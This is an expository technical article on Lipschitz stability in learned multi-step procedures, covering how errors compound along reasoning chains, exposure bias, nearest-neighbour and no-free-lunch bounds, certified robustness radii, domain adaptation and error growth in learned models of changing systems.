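# Lipschitz stability in learned multi-step procedures: error growth, guarantees and impossibility results

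## Procedures that consume their own outputs

A learned multi-step procedure applies a learned map repeatedly, with earlier outputs among the inputs of every later step. A language model that reasons step by step does this when it writes some text, reads that text back together with the question, and writes more. A robot controller does it too, since each movement changes the position from which the controller must choose the next one. Lipschitz stability requires that a small change in a single step's input change its output by at most a fixed multiple of that change, with the multiple known beforehand. Theorists adopt this condition because a wrong output becomes part of the next input, and without a limit on how much a step can amplify a change in its input, nothing limits how much the error can grow in later steps.

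A common formal description of language models comes from Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. They apply one fixed generator of tokens (words or pieces of words) repeatedly and use the last token as the answer. In the notation of *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026), the generator f takes a prompt x and produces the token f(x), then takes x with that token appended and produces another, and so on for K steps.

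*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works with larger units. It splits the procedure into an answer map, which answers one question, and a step rule (called a "chain rule" in the paper), which forms the next question from the prompt and all earlier questions and answers. The learned answer map is f and the correct one is g. The paper holds K fixed and leaves out randomness, although a working language model stops at a length that depends on the question and often draws its words at random.

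### One multiplication, two trajectories

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the set-up by multiplying 7 by 26 in four sub-questions: 7 × 2, ten times that result, 7 × 6, and the sum of the last two results. Suppose the learned answer map's only error is to give 15 for 7 × 2. The correct trajectory is the sequence of steps produced with the correct answers, and the own trajectory is the sequence produced with the learned map's answers.

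| Step | Correct trajectory | Own trajectory | Gap between answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 2 → 14 | 7 × 2 → 15 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 × 14 → 140 | 10 × 15 → 150 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 × 6 → 42 | 7 × 6 → 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 140 + 42 → 182 | 150 + 42 → 192 | 10 |

After step 1 the learned map makes no further mistake. It correctly computes 10 × 15 = 150 and 150 + 42 = 192, but the final sum should have been 140 + 42 = 182. The error grew from 1 to 10 because step 2 multiplies the first answer by ten. Step 3 was unaffected because it uses only the prompt. If the mistake had occurred there instead, giving 43 in place of 42, the result would have been 183, off by only 1. The final error therefore depends on how later steps use a wrong answer as well as on the number of mistakes.

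### Distances and Lipschitz constants

Calling a change small requires a measure of distance. The distance between two numbers is their absolute difference, so 14 and 15 are 1 apart. The distance between two points in a plane is the length of the straight line joining them, which is 5 for (0, 0) and (3, 4). For two strings of equal length, the distance can be the number of places where they differ. The choice of distance matters a good deal for text, because "10 × 14" and "90 × 14" differ in one character but have values of 140 and 1,260.

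The Lipschitz constant of a map is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Multiplication by ten has constant 10. Some maps have no Lipschitz constant. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) give squaring as an example in *Understanding Machine Learning*, because for any proposed constant L, squaring stretches the distance between 0 and 1 + L by a factor of 1 + L, which exceeds L. Between −5 and 5, however, squaring has constant 10, so the constant depends on the set of inputs as well as the map. Rounding to the nearest whole number has no Lipschitz constant even on a short interval around 0.5. It sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, which stretches the distance by a factor of 500, and closer pairs on either side of 0.5 are stretched further. A language model that picks the most probable word makes the same kind of jump.

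From here on, a map is stable if it has a finite Lipschitz constant that is stated in advance. Without the requirement to state it in advance, every map on a finite set of inputs would be stable, because there are only finitely many pairs to compare. For a map with several inputs, Zhang and colleagues add up the constants of the separate inputs. For example, addition of two numbers has constant 1 in each and therefore 2 in total. Raising both numbers by 1 raises the sum by 2.

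A contraction is a map whose Lipschitz constant is below 1, so it shrinks the differences between inputs. For example, halving turns a difference of 8 into 4, and halving again turns it into 2.

When one map feeds another, their constants multiply. Let h₂ act first, with constant L₂, and h₁ second, with constant L₁. Then for any inputs u and v,

|h₁(h₂(u)) − h₁(h₂(v))| ≤ L₁ · |h₂(u) − h₂(v)| ≤ L₁ · L₂ · |u − v|.

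The first inequality applies the constant of h₁ to the two outputs of h₂, and the second applies the constant of h₂ to the original inputs. If h₂ doubles distances and h₁ triples them, the composition multiplies distances by 6. Over 50 steps, a constant of 1.1 per step allows differences to grow by a factor of about 117, while a constant of 0.9 shrinks them to at most about half a percent of their original size. Much in this subject therefore depends on whether a constant is above or below 1.

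The product of the steps' Lipschitz constants is only an upper bound on the constant of the whole chain, which can be far lower. Take a map of the plane that stretches widths by ten, then one that stretches heights by ten. Each has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they enlarge everything tenfold, so the composition also has constant 10. Unlike in a plain composition, each step in a chain with a learned map can also add a new error to those carried over from earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues derive the exact amplification factor for that case.

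### Errors, risk and guarantees

A loss scores an answer against the correct one. The 0-1 loss is 0 if the answer is exactly right and 1 otherwise, while the absolute loss is the absolute difference between the two. Risk is the expected loss on the inputs the procedure will receive. If a procedure returns 192 instead of 182 on one input in a hundred and is right on the others, its risk is 0.01 under the 0-1 loss and 0.1 under the absolute loss. The risk of a multi-step procedure depends only on its final answers.

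Two measures describe how close f is to g. Suppose f and g agree on 99 inputs out of 100 and differ by 50 on the last. The uniform error, the largest distance between them over all inputs, is 50. The average error, their mean distance under a given distribution, is 0.5 if all inputs are equally likely. A test on sampled inputs estimates the average error but cannot rule out a rare large one. The estimate also holds only for the distribution the samples came from. If a procedure's early mistakes always lead it to the hundredth input, the error there is 50 every time.

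A worst-case guarantee is a bound on risk that holds for every problem satisfying the stated assumptions. For instance, if the uniform error is at most 0.1, the risk of a single step under the absolute loss is at most 0.1, whatever the inputs. Because the bound must cover every such problem, it may be far above the risk on ordinary problems.

### Training on correct steps, running on one's own

Training on worked solutions usually scores each step on the assumption that all earlier steps were correct. In use there is no worked solution, and the model reads its own earlier steps. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, write down both losses. With y₁, …, y_K for the correct steps, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_K for the model's own and ℓ for the loss, the two versions for the last step are:

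- in training, ℓ(f(x, y₁, …, y_{K−1}), y_K);
- in use, ℓ(f(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_{K−1}), y_K).

Standard fine-tuning on examples lowers the first and does not explicitly control the second. If a model in training answers 15 to 7 × 2, the next input still contains 14. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes this reset as a comfort zone, since the model never has to continue from its own mistake. The practice is called teacher forcing, and the resulting gap between training and use is called exposure bias. As *Generalization in Generation* (2019) points out, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the true tokens before it, so training a model to make the training texts probable automatically means scoring it on correct beginnings.

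The mismatch can do harm in two ways. In one, shown by the multiplication example, the procedure reaches the wrong last question and answers it correctly. Zhang and colleagues isolate this harm by splitting the risk. The correct-trajectory risk is the risk of f on the last question when all earlier steps were correct. It is 0 in the example, because f answers 140 + 42 with 182. The trajectory-mismatch risk compares f's answer to its own last question with f's answer to the correct last question, and here it is 10. The total risk is at most the sum of the two, provided that the correct trajectory ends in the right answer and the loss obeys the triangle inequality (the loss between two answers is never more than the sum of their losses to a third). A stability condition bounds the trajectory-mismatch risk, and if every constant is known, one can calculate how far apart a given error per step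 can drive the two trajectories at most.

The other harm is that a model may perform worse when its input contains mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns integers to common words, then supplied words turn by turn and asked for the running sum. They scored each update separately, so an error in the previous total did not count against the model.

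Sinha and colleagues found that models' accuracy per step declined as a run went on. Even if accuracy stayed at 99 percent per step, with errors independent and never corrected, the chance of a flawless run would fall below one half at step 69. To find out why accuracy declined, they rewrote the models' histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even for models with over 200 billion parameters that were almost perfect on a clean history.

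The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which are trained with reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training weakens a model's tendency to continue a text as it began, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns helps. Either way, the effect of earlier errors depends on training and set-up, so feeding a model its own output does not necessarily cause more errors. The difficulty of the step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models can keep a written counter, which needs only +1 per turn, at the same sizes at which they fail to keep a running sum.

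*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) had already cast doubt on the more alarming accounts. It tested a language model on 100-token prompts made of real text, the model's own earlier output, or shuffled or random text. If errors always accumulated, the shuffled prompts should have led to badly distorted text, yet the model continued them fairly well. Prose is probably a forgiving case because a paragraph has many acceptable continuations, unlike a running sum, which has only one.

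### Another stability with the same name

In learning theory, a learning algorithm is also called algorithmically stable if a small change in the training data barely changes the result. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) describes the usual test as deleting or resampling a little data, while Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David replace one training example. For example, if labels lie between 0 and 1 and a learner always predicts the mean of its 100 training labels, replacing one label changes the prediction by at most 0.01.

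Algorithmic stability does not imply that the learned function is Lipschitz, or vice versa. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the rounding function is algorithmically stable, but rounding has no Lipschitz constant. A learner that returns the map x when its training labels contain an even number of ones, and −x when the number is odd, always returns a function with Lipschitz constant 1. But changing a single label can switch it from one map to the other, so it is not algorithmically stable.

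Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that the average effect of replacing one training example equals the expected gap between risk and training error, so algorithmic stability protects against overfitting. It does not keep a procedure's own trajectory near the correct one. Proofs of algorithmic stability also use Lipschitz constants, but these bound how much the loss changes with the model's parameters, not with its input. *Robustness and Generalization* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) defines a related notion, robustness, which requires the loss on a test example to be similar to the loss on a nearby training example. This is closer to stability in the input, but it concerns a single prediction.

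### Two readings of "impossible without stability"

In the weak sense, an impossibility result means that the stated premises do not imply a bound. One case in which the premises hold and the error is large is enough to prove this. For example, the premise might be that f lies within 0.1 of g everywhere, and the hoped-for conclusion that the error stays below 1 after two steps. If the second question is 1,000 times the first answer, a discrepancy of 0.1 in the first answer becomes one of 100 in the second question. The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues has this form, although they call it a no-free-lunch theorem. They choose f, g and the step rule themselves, and the statement involves no learner or training set. The theorem leaves open whether any sensible training method would produce such an f, and a further premise might restore the bound.

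The strong reading is that every learner fails on some problem, which is closer to what "no free lunch" usually means. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this for yes-or-no classification when the training set is smaller than half the number of possible inputs. For every learning algorithm, there is a problem that some function solves perfectly but on which the algorithm has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof takes a set of 2m inputs, of which the learner sees at most m. Because the unseen inputs could have any labels, the learner is wrong on half of them when averaged over all possible labellings, and therefore on at least a quarter of the whole set. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) gives a computer-checked version.

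Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, accept that no learner working from data alone succeeds on every problem, so some assumption about the problem has to come from outside the data. They reject the stronger claim, sometimes drawn from these theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They trace that claim to an average that gives every conceivable problem equal weight, and object that this weighting already assumes learning is impossible.

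For multi-step procedures, the strong reading of an impossibility result is much harder to prove. It requires showing that every learner, however it uses its data, fails on some problem with the stated properties. A weak result leaves open the possibility that a better learner could avoid the bad cases, whereas the only way around a strong result is to narrow the class of problems.

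## What the condition buys for a single step, and what is impossible without it

In a single step, a learner sees the correct answers to some questions and must answer others. If the correct answer map g has a known Lipschitz constant, each answer the learner sees limits the possible answers to nearby questions. For example, if g maps numbers to numbers with constant 3, and g(2) = 10, then g(2.1) lies between 9.7 and 10.3, and g(3) lies between 7 and 13. Without a known constant, g(2.1) could be any number.

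Suppose a learned map f agrees with g at every training input, and let L_f and L_g be their Lipschitz constants. At a distance r from the nearest training input, f differs from its value at that input by at most L_f · r, and g by at most L_g · r. Since the two maps are equal at the training input, they can differ by at most (L_f + L_g) · r. This bound depends on both constants, so even a very smooth f has no guarantee if g can jump between two training inputs.

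### Nearest neighbours and the cost of dimension

The nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest learner to use this idea. It stores the training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David bound its risk in *Understanding Machine Learning* for yes-or-no labels and inputs from the d-dimensional unit cube. Labels may be partly random, so they write η(x) for the probability that input x has label 1, and assume that η has Lipschitz constant c. Let R* be the lowest risk that any classifier could reach, known as the Bayes risk. With m training examples, the expected risk of the nearest-neighbour rule under the 0-1 loss is at most

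2R* + 4c√d · m^(−1/(d+1)).

The proof begins by comparing the label at x with the label at its nearest neighbour x′. If η were the same at both points, the two labels would differ with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). For η(x) = 0.9 this is 18 percent, nearly twice the 10 percent error of the best possible guess, which explains the factor of 2. Because η(x′) can differ from η(x) by at most c times the distance between the points, that distance raises the probability of a mistake by at most the same amount. With c = 2, a neighbour 0.05 away adds at most 10 percentage points.

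To bound the distance, we cut the cube into small boxes. If a new input falls in a box that already contains a training example, its nearest neighbour is no further away than the length of the box's diagonal. A box that inputs are likely to fall in is rarely empty, and the expected total probability of the empty boxes is at most the number of boxes divided by 2.72m. Smaller boxes bring the neighbour closer but are more likely to be empty. The exponent −1/(d+1) comes from balancing these two effects.

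Using more neighbours can bring the factor of 2 close to 1. If the rule takes a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours, with k at least 10, the factor falls to 1 + √(8/k), which is 1.1 for k = 800. But the second term grows to (6c√d + k) · m^(−1/(d+1)), so a large k helps only with a great deal of data.

The dependence on dimension is harder to remove. To bring the second term of the nearest-neighbour bound below ε, m must be at least (4c√d/ε)^(d+1), which grows exponentially with d. *Understanding Machine Learning* also gives an exponential lower bound for every learner. For any whole number c above 1, there is a distribution with a c-Lipschitz η and a Bayes risk of 0 on which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4 whenever m is below (c+1)^d/2.

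The proof puts all the probability on a grid whose neighbouring points are 1/c apart, which gives (c+1)^d points in the cube. Two labels differ by at most 1 and two grid points are at least 1/c apart, so every labelling of the grid has a Lipschitz constant of at most c, and the Lipschitz condition rules none of them out. The no-free-lunch theorem for binary classification then applies to any learner that has seen fewer than half of the points.

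The table compares the two results for c = 2 and a Bayes risk of 0.

| Dimension d | Examples with which nearest neighbour is sure to reach an expected risk of 1/4 | Examples with which every learner still has an expected risk of at least 1/4 on some problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 93,000 | 4 |
| 10 | about 10²² | 29,524 |
| 20 | about 2 × 10⁴⁵ | about 1.7 billion |

The two results are very far apart, and the true requirement lies somewhere between them. Even the lower figures cannot be met in practice when each input is described by hundreds of numbers, as images and text are. A Lipschitz condition alone therefore cannot explain why learning from such data works. The data must have more structure. For instance, they might vary in far fewer directions than the number of values used to describe each input. Practitioners usually reduce the dimension before they apply a nearest-neighbour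 rule.

Representing the functions poses a similar difficulty. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, a neural network can approximate any Lipschitz function on a cube to any chosen precision. But a single network design that can approximate every function with Lipschitz constant 1 to a fixed precision needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the dimension.

Many problems have definite labels, so η takes only the values 0 and 1. If η is also c-Lipschitz, inputs with different labels must lie at least 1/c apart, so the data must leave an empty gap between the classes. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a milder requirement, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which allows some inputs to violate a given constant but limits their share by a function of that constant. For example, suppose inputs are uniform on the unit interval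 and labels switch from 0 to 1 at the midpoint. Only inputs within 0.01 of the midpoint violate a constant of 100, and they make up 2 percent of the total.

### Learning with no restriction at all

Without any limit on how labels may vary, no sample size guarantees a learner low error on every problem. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proved that for every learner and every sample size, there is a problem that some classifier solves perfectly but where the learner's expected risk is arbitrarily close to 1/2, the error rate of a coin toss.

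The argument is short. Take N equally likely inputs and let a separate fair coin decide the label of each. Once the coins have fallen, a perfect classifier exists, namely the list of labels. A learner with m examples next meets an input that is not among them with probability (1 − 1/N)^m. It then knows nothing about the label and is wrong half the time. Averaged over all labellings, its expected risk is at least

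½ · (1 − 1/N)^m,

and at least one labelling is as bad as the average. With 100 million examples and 10 billion possible inputs, this gives 0.495.

Bounding the Lipschitz constant blocks this argument by limiting N. If the inputs lie in the unit interval, N evenly spaced points are about 1/N apart, and labels that change from one point to the next have a constant of about N. If the constant is at most c, coin flips can set the labels of at most c + 1 evenly spaced points. In d dimensions the limit is (c+1)^d, the size of the grid used above. In this setting, then, the condition makes the amount of data needed finite rather than unlimited, though it may still be impractically large.

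In Devroye's theorem, the sample size is chosen before the bad problem, so a larger sample requires a different bad problem. The theorem is therefore compatible with learners whose risk approaches the best possible value on every fixed problem as data accumulate. But nobody can guarantee how fast that happens, even on a fixed problem. For every learner and every sequence of numbers that shrinks to 0, however slowly, Devroye constructs a single problem on which the learner's excess risk is above the sequence infinitely often. He concludes that any result about the speed of learning has to assume something about the distribution. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) also distinguish between one bad problem for all sample sizes and a new one for each. They add that their own lower bounds, which are of the second kind, still hold if the learner may use randomness.

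In a computer-checked proof of the related theorem for a finite sample, Hirata groups the possible labellings into pairs that differ only at one input outside the sample. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so any learner gives the same answer at that input for both, and the answer is wrong for exactly one of them. The expected risk on the worst labelling is at least 1/4. Since risk cannot exceed 1, it must exceed 1/8 with probability at least (1/4 − 1/8)/(1 − 1/8) = 1/7, which is the probability stated in the theorem.

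For a single step that is scored on average, a Lipschitz condition is one of several assumptions that make learning possible. Another common one is that the correct classifier belongs to a class of low VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class's members can label in every possible way. For example, the rules on a line that answer 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single point either way but can never label the left of two points 0 and the right one 1. Such a rule jumps at its threshold, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Yet a learner can find the threshold to good accuracy from a modest number of examples, because only the inputs between the last 1 and the first 0 remain in doubt.

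The learner also cannot check the assumption from data alone. A finite sample gives a lower bound on the constant of g, because if two nearby examples have very different answers, g must be steep somewhere between them. The sample gives no upper bound, because g could be arbitrarily steep between neighbouring examples, so that bound has to come from knowledge of the task.

### From a small average error to a small largest error

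Tests estimate the average error of f, but a guarantee for a chain often needs the uniform error. A Lipschitz condition connects the two.

Let inputs be spread evenly over the unit interval, let the difference f − g have constant Λ, and let e be the mean of |f(x) − g(x)|. The constant Λ is at most L_f + L_g, because the difference can change no faster than f and g do together. Suppose that |f − g| reaches its peak M at the point p. It can fall away from the peak at a rate of at most Λ, so at every x

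|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ M − Λ · |x − p|.

The graph of |f − g| must therefore cover a triangle of height M with sides of slope Λ. The triangle has the least room when p is at an end of the interval, where only half of it fits. That half has a base of M/Λ and an area of M²/(2Λ). The mean error equals the area under the graph, so e is at least M²/(2Λ), and hence

M ≤ √(2Λe).

This holds when M is at most Λ, so that the half triangle fits in the interval. With Λ = 2 and e = 0.001, the peak is at most √0.004, or about 0.063. The bound is exact because a difference shaped like that half triangle attains it. Here the bound is about 63 times the average error, and halving it requires cutting the average error to a quarter.

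If inputs are not equally likely but their density is at least ρ everywhere, the same argument gives the bound √(2Λe/ρ). Where the density is 0, a small average error does not directly limit the error. The error there can exceed the error at the nearest input that does occur by at most Λ times the distance between the two inputs.

Without a Lipschitz condition, the conversion fails completely. If f equals g everywhere except at one point, where it is off by a million, the average error is still exactly 0, because a single point has probability 0 under a uniform distribution. Requiring f and g to be continuous does not help. If they differ only by a triangular spike 1,000 high and two billionths wide, the average error is one millionth, and a test on a few thousand random inputs would almost certainly miss the spike.

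The conversion is weaker in higher dimensions, because a narrow cone takes up very little of a high-dimensional cube. By the same calculation, the largest possible peak in d dimensions is proportional to (Λ^d · e)^(1/(d+1)). With Λ = 2 and an average difference of one millionth, the difference can reach 1.15 at a corner of the cube in ten dimensions, but stays below 0.002 in one dimension. A low average test error and a moderate constant are therefore strong evidence about the worst case only when inputs vary in few directions.

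### Certified radii and the product of layer constants

When a step picks the highest-scoring option, its choice jumps wherever the top two options tie, so the choice has no Lipschitz constant. But if the scores have one, we can use it to calculate how far an input can move without changing the choice.

Let a classifier compute one score per option, and let the whole list of scores, measured by straight-line distance, have constant L. The margin at an input is the highest score minus the second highest. If the input moves by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L · r. The gap between two scores changes most when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. For a total movement of L · r, each of them then moves by L · r/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 · L · r. No other option can overtake the leader as long as

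r < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. For a margin of 2 and L = 10, it is 2/14.1, or about 0.14. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of total length 0.14 could alter one of these numbers by 36 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or all of them equally by less than one level each.

Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the radius unchanged, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, and both grow tenfold. A certificate guarantees only that the decision stays the same, not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that ignores its input and always prefers the same option has L = 0, so no change to the input alters its answer, even when that answer is wrong.

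Where the classes come close together, a correct classifier also cannot have large certified radii. If it correctly gives different labels to two inputs 0.2 apart, their certified regions cannot overlap, so at least one of the radii is 0.1 or less. Redko and colleagues note that if no ball of radius γ around a possible input contains both labels, the labelling itself has Lipschitz constant 1/(2γ) on the inputs that occur.

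The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix stretches distances by at most the matrix's spectral norm, which software can compute. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, has constant 1. Ten layers with constant 1.5 each give a bound of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With that bound, a margin of 2 certifies a radius of only about 0.025.

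This product can be far above the true constant. Suppose a small block turns a number x into the pair (x, −x), applies ReLU to both, and subtracts the second result from the first. For x = 5 it computes 5 − 0 = 5, and for x = −5 it computes 0 − 5 = −5. The block always returns its input, so its true constant is 1, but the first and last layers each have constant √2, which makes the layer product 2. A chain of ten such blocks still returns its input, but its layer product is 1,024, so any radius calculated from that product is about a thousand times too small.

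The product of the layer constants is a loose bound because it is calculated as if each layer received its input along the direction it stretches most and every ReLU passed the signal through. Measuring the network's slope at sampled inputs gives only a lower bound on its constant, since the network may be steeper at other inputs, so it cannot guarantee a limit on error growth. Designers can avoid much of this difficulty by limiting the layer constants during training, as in Lipschitz-constrained transformers. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1 at any depth.

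### Training on one distribution, testing on another

The nearest-neighbour bound assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. This assumption fails in a multi-step procedure, where the questions depend on the procedure's own earlier answers. The general problem is domain adaptation, in which a learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution, and often unlabelled inputs from a target distribution, and must do well on the target. Redko and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on a company mailbox and then used on someone's private mail. Covariate shift is the case where the input distribution changes but the rule that assigns correct labels does not. A procedure trained on correct trajectories faces covariate shift, because g stays the same and only the questions change.

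A learner can fail on the target even when the source and target share the same labeling rule. Suppose all source inputs are at 0 and have label 1, while all target inputs are at 1. The learner knows that the correct classifier assigns label 1 up to some threshold and 0 beyond it. Thresholds of 0.5 and 2 both fit the source perfectly, but they give opposite labels to the whole target. No amount of permitted data can distinguish them, so in at least one of the two cases, any given learner fails at least half the time.

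A Lipschitz condition can settle this example if the constant is small enough. If η has a Lipschitz constant of 0.3, then η(1) is at least 0.7, so label 1 is the right guess at the target. With a constant of 1 or more, η(1) could be anything from 0 to 1, and the condition doesn't help.

Upper bounds on the target risk generally add two terms to the source risk: a measure of how far apart the two input distributions are, and a term for how well any single classifier in the class can do on both. Redko and colleagues report theorems from 2010, by Ben-David and coauthors, which show that both terms are necessary. Under covariate shift, and for classes such as the threshold rules, every learner at every sample size faces some problem where its target risk is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2, even though a classifier exists that is almost perfect on both distributions. Similar input distributions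 are also not enough if no classifier in the class does well on both.

Adaptation can remain hard even when the source covers every input that the target does. A stricter condition guarantees this coverage by requiring the source to give every set of inputs at least, say, half the probability that the target gives it. The target risk of any classifier is then at most twice its source risk. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) showed that the total number of examples needed, labelled and unlabelled together, still grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions about how source and target relate, and even when a member of a small class is perfect on the target.

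A small construction shows why. N inputs come in pairs, and a coin flip for each pair determines which member has label 1 and which has label 0. The source is uniform over all N inputs. The target is uniform over either the inputs labelled 1 or those labelled 0, and another coin flip determines which. The best classifier for the target is therefore constant, always 1 or always 0, and a single labelled target example would reveal which.

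The learner has only labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It can learn about the target's label from these only if a source example and a target input fall in the same pair. With n examples in total, the probability that this happens is at most n²/(2N). If it doesn't happen, the learner can only guess, because the two possible labels for the target are equally likely.

The problem remains hard for the learner under a Lipschitz condition. If the N inputs lie on the grid described earlier, with neighbouring points 1/c apart, every labelling has a Lipschitz constant of at most c. With c = 3 and 20 dimensions, the grid has 4²⁰ points, or about a trillion. A learner with 300,000 examples has about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one informative coincidence. Redko and colleagues list a 2012 hardness result that also assumes covariate shift, a limit on the ratio of the two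 distributions and a Lipschitz labelling.

In this family of problems, the Lipschitz condition is necessary but not sufficient in practice. Without it, N can be arbitrarily large, and no single sample size works for every problem. The condition limits N to at most (c+1)^d, so a finite sample is enough, but the required size grows like the square root of that bound. Reducing that size would require more assumptions or labelled examples from the target.

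However, most of the examples in such a large sample don't need labels. In some settings, Ben-David and Urner obtain upper bounds that almost match their lower bounds with a sample of mostly unlabelled target inputs, which are often much cheaper to collect than labels. The number of labelled source examples then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way, not on the size of the domain.

*On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes a measure of how hard a particular shift is, which a worst-case bound does not provide. The measure is the entropy of the target labels given the source and target samples, meaning the uncertainty that remains about the labels once the learner has taken all its data into account. The paper proves a lower bound on the risk of any learner in terms of this entropy. In the construction with pairs, the entropy stays at its maximum of one bit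 per label until the first coincidence and then drops to 0. Calculating it requires prior probabilities for the possible labelling rules, so this result too depends on an assumption from outside the data.

Letting the learner abstain is another way to get a guarantee, and it needs no Lipschitz condition. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) studies a learner that knows a class of low VC dimension containing the correct classifier, sees unlabelled target inputs, and may abstain. It must be wrong on at most a share ε of target inputs and abstain on at most a share ε of source inputs. This guarantee provably requires both the unlabelled inputs and the option to abstain.

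Their algorithm first trains a classifier on the source and splits the inputs according to its predictions. Within each part, it trains further classifiers to tell target inputs from source inputs, and it declines those that clearly come from the target alone. The share of target inputs it declines is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If that distance is 0.3, the algorithm may decline slightly more than 30 percent of target inputs. A multi-step procedure that worked this way would stop or request help whenever its earlier answers produced a question unlike those it was trained on.

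## How an error grows along a chain

In a chain, every step inherits the errors of earlier steps and can add one of its own. Suppose a procedure applies a learned map f over and over, starting from the same state as the correct map g. Let E_k be the distance between the procedure's state and the correct state after k steps, and let e be the uniform error of f. If f has Lipschitz constant L, then

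E_k ≤ L · E_{k−1} + e.

To see why, let s be the correct state before step k and ŝ the procedure's own state. The correct map g takes s to g(s), and the learned map f takes ŝ to f(ŝ). We compare both outputs with f(s), the output of the learned map at the correct state. The distance from f(ŝ) to f(s) is at most L · E_{k−1}, because f stretches distances by at most L. The distance from f(s) to g(s) is at most e. By the triangle inequality, the distance from f(ŝ) to g(s) is at most L · E_{k−1} + e.

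Since E_0 is 0, the recursion gives E_1 ≤ e, then E_2 ≤ e + Le, and after K steps

E_K ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^{K−1}).

The bound multiplies the last step's error by 1 and the first step's error by L^{K−1}. If L is below 1, the sum of these factors over all K steps never exceeds 1/(1 − L) for any K. If L is 1, the sum is K, so the bound grows linearly. If L is above 1, the sum is (L^K − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially with K. The table gives this sum, which is the number by which the bound multiplies e.

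| Steps K | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | about 137,800 |

To guarantee a final error below 1 after 100 steps, e must be below about 0.1 for L = 0.9, below 0.01 for L = 1, and below about 0.000007 for L = 1.1.

The comparison could also go through g(ŝ), the correct output at the procedure's own state. Then L is the Lipschitz constant of g instead of f, so the bound holds with whichever constant is smaller. The argument through f(s) requires f to be accurate only at states on the correct trajectory, which worked solutions cover, while the argument through g(ŝ) requires f to be accurate at the states the procedure actually reaches.

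### Learned models of changing systems

Much of the earlier work on this recursion comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict how its actions change its surroundings and then plans with those predictions. To look ten steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back in as the next input. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, bounded such a model's error over many steps in terms of its training error. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tightened that bound slightly and extended it to systems that behave randomly.

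A random system requires a distance between probability distributions. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. For distributions μ and ν, it is

W(μ, ν) = inf E[distance between X and Y],

where the infimum runs over all ways of drawing X and Y together such that X has distribution μ and Y has distribution ν. In other words, we pair up the outcomes of the two distributions so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible.

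For example, suppose the real system moves an object by +1 or −1 with equal probability, while the model predicts +1.1 or −1.1. Pairing the two positive outcomes and the two negative ones gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. The total variation distance is 1, its highest possible value, because the two distributions share no outcomes. It would still be 1 if the model predicted +50 or −50. The Wasserstein distance suits this problem better because a nearly correct prediction should count as a small error.

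Suppose that for every state and action, the predicted distribution of the next state lies within Wasserstein distance e of the true one. Asadi and colleagues prove that after K steps, the predicted and true distributions are at most e · (1 + L + … + L^{K−1}) apart, where L is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the real system's. Their proof uses the two comparisons described above, with distributions in place of states.

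They represent a random model as a random choice among deterministic maps and take the largest Lipschitz constant among those maps. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. The constant is 2, because a wall can stop one of two neighbouring robots while the other moves on, which doubles the distance between them. After ten steps, the bound is 1,023 times e. This bound is useless on a small grid, because no error can exceed the size of the grid.

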